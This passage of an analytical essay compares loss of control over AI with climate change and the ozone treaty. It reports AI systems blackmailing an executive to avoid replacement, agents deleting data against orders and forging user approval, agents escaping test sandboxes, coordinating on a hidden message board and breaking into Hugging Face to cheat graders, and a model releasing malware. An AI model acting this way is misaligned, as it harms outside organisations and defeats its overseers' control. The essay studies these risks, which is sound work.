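In a study that Anthropic published the same year, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company to test whether they would act against their operators. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero. Later models blackmailed much less often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, hardly ever did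 so in these scenarios, though it also often recognised that it was being tested.

The usual objection is that such scenarios are contrived. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects the criticisms, including that researchers have "crafted" experiments "in ways that encourage the model to generate unethical behaviour". Such an experiment may show only that a model can misbehave when pushed, not that it tends to. Lynch's group had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and said that they knew of no such case in real use. Researchers can still use these tests to find out what a model might do, but not how often such things happen outside the laboratory.

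### Counting failures in ordinary use

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for scheming by AI systems by searching X, formerly Twitter, for users' complaints. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, so their figures include agents that openly ignore an order.

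The researchers began with 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model discarded 94.6 per cent, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read these, including any screenshots, and scored each out of 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. After they merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

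Most of the 698 incidents are minor or uncertain. Seventy-four per cent (516) scored 5, which means that scheming or something related to it is the more plausible explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is fairly minor, or there is some doubt about the report's credibility. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and none scored 9.

The single 8 went to an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer in charge, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's owner later published its instructions, which had not told it to do anything like this. Another agent, which had access to a user's email, deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Claude once wrote a message in which the user appeared to approve the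 release of a website, released the website, and then said that the user had written the message.

These cases weaken the objection that misbehaviour occurs only in contrived tests, and some caused serious harm. One coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work, and another, asked to clear temporary files, wiped a whole drive of photographs and client projects. Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service, causing a 13-hour disruption that Amazon blamed on badly set permissions. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the worse the harm, the harder it was to show that scheming had caused it; an agent that wipes a drive, for example, may just have misunderstood the request.

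The figure that made news was the increase. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, which is 4.9 times as many. Some of this could reflect growing interest in the subject, so they compared it with the number of posts that had passed the first screening, which rose from 31,159 to 53,449:

319 / 65 ≈ 4.9

53,449 / 31,159 ≈ 1.7

4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9

Incidents per post therefore nearly tripled. The study's own calculation, which averages the daily ratios, gives a 2.94-fold increase, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Complaints about AI in general rose only 1.3-fold.

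This correction allows for people talking more about scheming, but not for people using agents more. Several new agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model run a person's email and other accounts. Suppose agents did three times as much work in the last month as in the first, and a user who saw a failure was 1.6 times as likely to post convincing evidence of it. Together these would produce a 4.8-fold increase (3 × 1.6), almost the whole rise, without any change in how the models behaved. Both numbers are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors acknowledge that they would need the total number of interactions to measure how inclined models are to scheme.

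The user reports are another weakness, because people can fake screenshots or leave out what they asked the agent to do. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their average rating was 0.77. That is respectable, but the comparison slightly favors Claude because the average of two people's ratings is steadier than either person's alone.

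Some of the most striking reports rest on confessions by AI systems. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, a coding agent that had invented data to hide an unfixed bug told its user that it had been "rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry". The invented data is good evidence of a failure, but the agent's explanation is much weaker evidence of its cause. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even for simple addition, and a model is likely to produce a confession when an angry user demands one. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told the site that such behaviour is dangerous, but that companies are also to blame for marketing these tools for unsuitable tasks.

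The think tank has continued counting incidents since February 2026 through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government's AI Security Institute funds. The Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (Sina, 2026) gives the observatory's figures up to August, which are easier to compare as daily rates.

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
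| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) correctly reports a record, but the rate was only 8 per cent above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. The rate had halved by June before rising again. These swings more likely come from particular products and from how ready users are to post. Agents' behaviour is unlikely to have improved that much and then worsened, and use of agents probably did not fall by half. In July, for instance, news of a serious break-in by AI agents may have prompted people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

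The observatory believes that its count is too low. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of the year's cases came from software developers, and the observatory can record a failure only if someone notices it and posts about it on X. The share of failures that go unreported probably changes over time, which would distort the trend. The News International also reports the observatory's finding that a growing share of incidents shows more severe deception. This finding is less sensitive to the number of agents in use, but it could still reflect agents doing longer and more important jobs.

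### Break-ins during tests

The developers themselves disclosed the serious incidents of summer 2026, so the evidence for these incidents does not depend on screenshots. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI had been using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could attack software. The models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the exercises, and took the answers from its database.

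OpenAI had switched off several guardrails to measure the models' full ability. It had made the models less likely to refuse requests for cyber attacks, and had turned off the programs that normally block such activity and the safeguards it uses for agents on long tasks. But it had not intended to give the models open access to the internet. The barrier against this was still in place, and the models got through it.

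According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, far more than the one or two first suspected. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face traced some 17,600 actions over four and a half days. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed about 147 hours to check them all, or nearly four working weeks.

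According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they broke into Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not, so the break-in gained them nothing. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another recognised that the task did not cover Hugging Face and paused, until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

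OpenAI also found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents more and more often probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access and sent one another unauthorised messages. This is the most direct evidence of a rising failure rate, because OpenAI searched records of the run afterwards with its latest monitoring methods, so the increase is not a result of people watching more closely as the run went on. However, the evidence comes from a single run of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

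OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble several times before the company began stopping the runs. The first message on the agents' message board dates from 12 May. In late May one team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity overloaded a server. Security staff repaired it and allowed the cyber tests to resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. By then Hugging Face had detected the intruders, contained them and told the public.

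In this case, people could sense the problem but failed at deciding what to do about it. Once OpenAI decided to act, it could still halt the agents and lock away the main model's weights. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident is closer to a deviation, which people can contain fairly easily, than to a bounded loss of control.

Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The instructions had said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where it was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen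 computers unrelated to the test. The model had reasoned that this would be an actual attack and "not okay" on the real internet, but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group, lists Meta as the third company to admit that summer that its models had reached other organisations' systems without consent. The British AI Security Institute also disclosed an incident from tests in which it had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by an agent running Claude Mythos 5 and two by one running GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm, but considered this the first clear real-world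 case of an AI system combining autonomy and deception without being specifically prompted to.

People disagree about what these incidents show about control. Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI's carelessness, and Anthropic described its own cases as a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over what it alleges were 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the one at Hugging Face (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). That number depends on what the state counts as a loss of control.

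The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, places the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases at level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 5. One of its reasons is that they occurred "in deployment, not just in testing", but this uses "deployment" loosely, since only the victims' systems were in ordinary use. It also notes that in all the cases people had disabled some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. A sceptic could reasonably reply that people created all three conditions and can remove them.

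But one detail in the institute's account is hard to explain by carelessness alone. OpenAI said that the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The same barrier failed with later models because they were more persistent and more skilled. This is a decline in control, even if a better barrier would have restored it.

### What employees say

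AI companies keep their strongest models internal, so outsiders know least about the systems for which control matters most. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the article, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

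OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that last point, because the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only and still reached the outside world.

Employees can see test results that nobody else can, so their doubts carry some weight. But outsiders cannot check those results, and the employees who worry most may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Neither company denied in its reply that the models are hard to control. However, doubting that a model is ready for release is different from having lost control of it, and a company that holds back a model because of its staff's doubts is exercising control.

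### Evidence of improvement

Developers have become better at removing faults they can measure. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5's reasoning model was deceptive in 2.1 per cent of a sample of realistic conversations, compared with 4.8 per cent for o3. The next month Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI described training that cut covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

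AI models can now do some of this work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this works on large models, developers could correct known faults far faster. An important limit is that each of the ten failures had a measurement the agents could try to improve. By contrast, nobody had a measurement for agents building their own message board until some had done it.

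Monitoring has also expanded. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside reviewers who tested the monitoring of AI agents found progress, but they also found ways for an agent to escape notice. Wider monitoring should reveal more incidents for a while, even if the models behave no worse.

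Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the best aligned the company had released on nearly every measure, but also as probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The card compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a beginner would because the skilled guide takes them up harder climbs.

### A mixture, with exposure rising fastest

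The best-supported explanation for most of the record is that companies and users have given agents more work and more access. With that access, a fault that would once have spoiled a paragraph can now wipe a drive. In OpenAI's figures, the share of deceptive answers fell from 4.8 to 2.1 per cent. Even if that fall carried over fully to real use, people would need to use the models only 2.3 times as much to bring the number of deceptive answers back to its earlier level.

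Failures have also become more serious. In 2025, the most alarming behaviour took place in tests set in fictional companies. A year later, organisations that had no part in testing faced intrusions. This was partly because people had switched off safeguards. The models' greater ability also seems to have contributed, since earlier models gave up at the same barrier.

The trend in failures per task is much less clear. The rate has fallen for several faults that developers measure and train against, but it rose for at least two during one OpenAI training run. The observatory's counts don't show a clear trend either, since they halved and then doubled again within five months.

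Some of the apparent decline comes from people looking harder. The earliest of Anthropic's three cases dates from April, and the company found it only because it searched its old records after the news about Hugging Face. The cluster of cases in July and August therefore partly reflects when they were disclosed. It also means a model gained access to another organisation's systems and nobody noticed for about three months. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. That fits the Anthropic case better than the OpenAI one, where people saw the signs but misjudged them.

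The evidence therefore strongly supports premise 4's claim that control is weak. There is also good evidence that control is declining over the most capable models under test, which have become able to get past some of the barriers around them, but nobody has shown a decline for the agents that most people use. The companies could largely settle the question by publishing how many tasks their agents carry out, how many serious failures occur per million tasks, and how long each failure went unnoticed.

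## Whether a known remedy makes climate change easier to control

People can know how to limit climate change and still not control it. Scientists have known since at least 1979 that burning less carbon would limit global warming, yet people now burn about twice as much as they did then.

### The same test for both remedies

A critic can say that if "stop burning carbon" counts as a known remedy, so does "stop training stronger AI models". Ending emissions would hold the temperature roughly steady, and ending training would prevent most of the danger from future models. But the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there, and existing models would stay in use, including some whose weights anyone can download.

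Hinton judged the remedies for climate change and AI by different tests. Both dangers have a remedy that would work if people carried it out, but nobody has yet shown that people will carry out a remedy for either.

Hinton's defenders can reply that stopping carbon emissions and stopping AI development would require different sacrifices. People burn fossil fuels for heat, light and transport, much of which wind turbines, solar panels and batteries can supply instead. Nobody has a proven way to get the benefits of very capable AI without the danger, partly because both come from the same abilities. For example, a model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for a thief. Hinton himself wrote, in a May 2023 tweet that Daniel quotes, that people should keep developing AI because it might do so much good, but should put comparable resources into making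 it safe.

Some researchers are looking for a safer substitute. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop an AI that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It is too early to say whether such a system could do most of what people want from agents.

The reply is sound for 2026, but it would have been much weaker in 1979, when solar panels mainly powered satellites and remote equipment. Climate scientists could say what people should stop doing, but engineers could not offer an affordable replacement for most of it. AI may be at a similar stage. The comparison also favours the critic in another way, because closing a coal-fired power station takes away electricity that people already use, whereas a halt to AI training would leave them with all the AI they have now. They would lose only future improvements, though these might include cures for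 diseases.

### What the climate remedy has achieved

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that greenhouse gas emissions came to 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting methane and other gases as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The estimate is in UNEP's summary of its latest annual report, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The total was 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, but it could be wrong by 5.5 billion either way, so UNEP cannot tell whether emissions rose or fell. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion.

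Current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, and warming would still reach 2.6 °C if countries fully met their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8 °C under current policies, but 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries met their pledges, so the outlook has not improved.

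It has improved a great deal over ten years. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 4 °C, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. At the IPCC's 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the difference of 1.2 °C corresponds to

1.2 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 2,700 billion tonnes

or about as much as people have emitted since 1850. Policy does not deserve all the credit, because forecasters have also changed their methods and their assumptions about economic growth. Even so, few other efforts to prevent a harm have shifted a forecast so far.

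Much of the improvement comes from cheaper clean energy. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, from 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour to 4.4. Over roughly the same period, the world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts to nearly 1,900 at the end of 2024. The growth and the fall in cost reinforce each other. Since the 1970s the price of panels has dropped by about 20 per cent each time total capacity has doubled, so

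price after n doublings = starting price × 0.8ⁿ

and ten doublings bring it down to about a tenth. Coal and oil show no such trend. UNEP says that solar and wind have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Power stations therefore emitted 0.9 per cent less than the year before, although total fossil emissions rose by 0.7 per cent.

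The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that fossil fuels will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. The research group attributes the fall to solar and wind power, but also to the conflict with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. New solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles offset only about two-thirds of the emissions growth that rising energy demand would have caused, so emissions would probably have risen without the war. They may not fall at all, since Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) shows that emissions also fell by 3.3 per cent when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis and 5.7 per cent in the pandemic year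 of 2020, and later reached a new high each time.

In Paris, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. UNEP now considers overshooting 1.5 °C unavoidable. On the best path still open, warming would reach 1.7 or 1.8 °C before coming back down to 1.5 °C by 2100, and emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Countries' pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. The world would have to cut emissions by 5.7 per cent a year, roughly matching the fall of 2020 every year for a decade, but without lockdowns. In 2019, cuts of 5.0 per cent a year would have been enough to keep any overshoot slight.

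Anne Olhoff, one of UNEP's authors, blames "decades postponing cuts to emissions" (quoted by Shah (2026), in *Five Facts You Need To Know*). Humanity does not control the climate by Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which requires people to achieve their goals reliably. But because people know the remedy, they have been able to make the outcome much better than it would have been.

### The ozone layer

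Countries acted much faster to protect ozone, a gas in the stratosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported that about a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later 24 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened this to a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996 and in poorer ones by 2010. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty covers. UN scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

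Only a few chemical companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had long opposed regulation, but said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The treaty created that market and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, although the story is often told as one of complete knowledge followed by action. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements that month, and the main substitute gases for refrigerators were not yet on sale. This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that a firm rule can lead people to develop a substitute. But DuPont's chemists already had candidate gases to test, and AI researchers have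 no equivalent. Some of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those too.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

AI developers have now tried stopping, though only briefly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would have a "critical" ability to attack computers, and that it was slowing work on the model (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Axios reported that on 18 August the company paused some of its training by reward for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face as reasons. The company also moved resources into safety work, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

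By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described stronger safeguards, and the company went on preparing the model for release. Ten days later Astra was on the market, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive individual plan.

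The second pause began after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, but kept its public products running. The Chinese newspaper report 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) says that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a reviewer received it three minutes later. The response was much faster than in the Hugging Face incident, when agents began using their improvised message board on 12 May and OpenAI did not start stopping the runs until 19 July. But a mechanism for stopping the research model failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model had attempted to escape even though its training had already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI abandoned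 that training run and planned a new one.

The pauses led to lasting changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release. Training now takes place offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a model's output must end within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also called for developers to write a structured safety argument before they continue any advanced training by reward. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

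These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while and keep its customers. They do not show that a halt of the kind Hinton called unrealistic is possible, because OpenAI stopped in order to make further training safer and resumed it both times. The cost of stopping also rises steeply with time. Suppose that rivals continue to double the length of task their models can complete every 3.6 months, the latest reported rate, while one company makes no progress. After a pause of t months, the rivals will have gained a factor of

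2^(t / 3.6)

If a company paused for 11 days, its rivals' AI systems would become able to handle tasks about 7 per cent longer. If it paused for six months, the length proposed in the 2023 open letter, they would become able to handle tasks more than three times as long. A company might accept the shorter pause on its own, but it would probably accept the longer one only if its rivals paused too.

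### Asking rivals to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of two rival companies came close to asking for this. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, and Altman supported him. At an OpenAI staff meeting, Altman also raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought that agreement with competitors might be difficult. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said laboratories may need to slow down as AI takes over more of the research and as monitoring becomes less reliable.

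Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down. It generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because this harms customers much as price fixing does. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit may well fail, because similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients from talking to one another.

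A government could remove this obstacle by setting the pace itself. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining joint action by laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier, but it leaves the details for later. So far the American government has relied on promises. Leading companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps should make the companies easier to check, but they do not require anyone to slow down.

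In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026), a company director who invests in AI companies, contrasts such promises with what governments have built for the climate, including the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and compulsory disclosures by listed companies in Australia. Chatonsky calls for a version of the IPCC for AI that would report about every six months. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it is far younger and less influential than the IPCC. Emissions have risen for most of the time since the IPCC was founded in 1988, which is a reason not to expect too much of such a body.

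### How the cases differ

| | Ozone layer | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A few chemical companies and their governments | Nearly 200 governments and billions of users | A handful of leading companies, mainly in the US and China |
| Time from cause to harm | Years to decades | Decades | Minutes for some failures, unknown for the worst |
| Reversibility | Recovery within about 80 years | Very slow | Easy for small failures, impossible for a permanent loss of control |
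| Substitutes | Ready within a few years | Cheap for electricity and cars, harder for steel and aircraft | None proven |
| Checking compliance | Few factories to inspect | Fair for emissions, excellent for carbon dioxide in the air | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Who profits from delay | CFC makers, until they had substitutes | Producers of fossil fuels | Developers and their investors |

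AI's only clear advantage over climate change is that fewer people must act. Its harms also follow their causes more quickly, which lets people learn from failures sooner but leaves less time to correct mistakes. OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks of its incidents, whereas governments have waited decades for warming to become obvious.

Climate change is also far from fully reversible. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or over 4 billion a year. Removal methods other than planting forests now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which is less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. Chatonsky still considers losing control of AI irreversible in a stronger sense, because people could no longer decide to begin the repair.

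Oil and AI companies can both profit from delay, but they have argued differently in public. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science. Leaders of AI companies talk openly about catastrophe. In *Is AI digital coal?*, the futurist Steffen (2026) suspects that some of them do so to make their products and expertise seem more important, and compares this to an imagined Exxon boast in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. That may be true of some, but it cannot explain why a company would stop its own training. A slowdown might even benefit the leading companies if it also held back those behind them.

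### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to both AI and climate change. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

Fossil fuels fit this dilemma almost perfectly. When Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, there were hardly any cars and few power stations, but he had no measurements to prove that the effect mattered. By the time Charney's panel confirmed the danger in 1979, most of the world's industry, transport and heating ran on coal, oil and gas. CFCs were also in general use when people discovered their harm, yet governments replaced them within a decade or so. That was easier because manufacturers could put a new gas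 into much the same refrigerators, whereas replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding power grids and steelworks. A good substitute can therefore make it possible to control a technology's harm even after the technology is in wide use.

People have had unusually early warnings about AI, from Turing in 1951 to the break-ins of 2026. But they still do not know which harms will occur, and companies are already giving agents work that would be hard to take back. OpenAI faced a small version of the dilemma with Astra over five weeks. In early August it did not know whether the model was dangerous, and few people outside the company would have missed it. By the time OpenAI was sure, customers were waiting for the product.

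Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A coal-fired power station does badly on this test because it may run for 40 years. An AI model can do better, because a company that keeps it on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, although the company cannot get the weights back once it has published them.

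## Whether knowing less makes the danger greater

The last step of the argument is that poor understanding of AI makes its danger harder to deal with. People often treat three claims as one: that ignorance raises the expected harm, that it justifies more caution, and that it makes AI a higher priority than climate change. Each could be true even if the others were false.

### When uncertainty raises expected harm

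Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the damage from global warming grows with the square of the temperature rise. A rise of exactly 3 °C then does 3², or 9, units of damage. If scientists can say only that the rise will be 1.5 °C or 4.5 °C, with an even chance of each, the average rise is still 3 °C, but the expected damage is

(0.5 × 1.5²) + (0.5 × 4.5²) = 1.125 + 10.125 = 11.25

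The bad case adds more damage than the good case saves. If damage grew in proportion to warming, the expected damage would be 3 units in both situations. If damage levelled off at high temperatures, uncertainty would lower the expected damage. Economists generally assume that climate damage accelerates as the planet warms, so uncertainty about the amount of warming is a reason to cut emissions faster.

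Human extinction is different because it either happens or doesn't. Suppose everyone agrees that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing it. If instead the chance could be 1 or 19 per cent, and both seem equally likely, the average is still 10 per cent and the expected harm is the same. So not knowing the odds doesn't imply that they are high. Ignorance raises the expected harm only if it makes extinction more likely, for instance because developers can't find a fault in time to fix it. Amodei makes this kind of argument.

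### Weitzman's argument

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the most extreme climate outcomes could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Researchers have limited evidence about climate sensitivity, so they are unsure of the spread of possible values as well as the best estimate. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning the probability falls only slowly as the warming gets more extreme.

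To see why this matters, suppose that each extra degree doubles the damage. If each degree is also a third as likely as the one before, it adds two-thirds as much to the expected damage, and the total is finite:

1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3

If damage doubles with each degree of warming while the probability halves, every degree adds the same amount to the expected damage, and the total has no limit. In a fat tail, the probability eventually falls more slowly than by any fixed ratio, so damage that doubles with each degree eventually grows faster than the probability falls. Weitzman also assumed that the loss of welfare grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

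William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the infinity comes from the assumption about welfare. If human survival has a finite value, however large, the expected loss is finite too. People also don't behave as if the theorem were true, since they spend only modest sums looking for asteroids. Weitzman accepted that a limit was needed, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the economist sets it.

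Weitzman listed runaway computer systems among comparable catastrophes. His reasoning applies to AI, but AI has no equivalent of his data. He took from the studies of the time a chance of about 5 per cent that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C. Later evidence has thinned that tail, and the IPCC's "very likely" range now stops at 5 °C. AI researchers have no scale like temperature for measuring how bad things could get, so they have to assume the shape of the tail. The theorem is also useless for setting priorities, because if warming and AI both have infinite expected harm, neither harm is larger.

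### Two ways of stating a risk

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees. If confidence is high enough, the IPCC may add a likelihood in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. In 2021 it had only medium confidence that the Atlantic current that warms Europe would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and it gave no likelihood.

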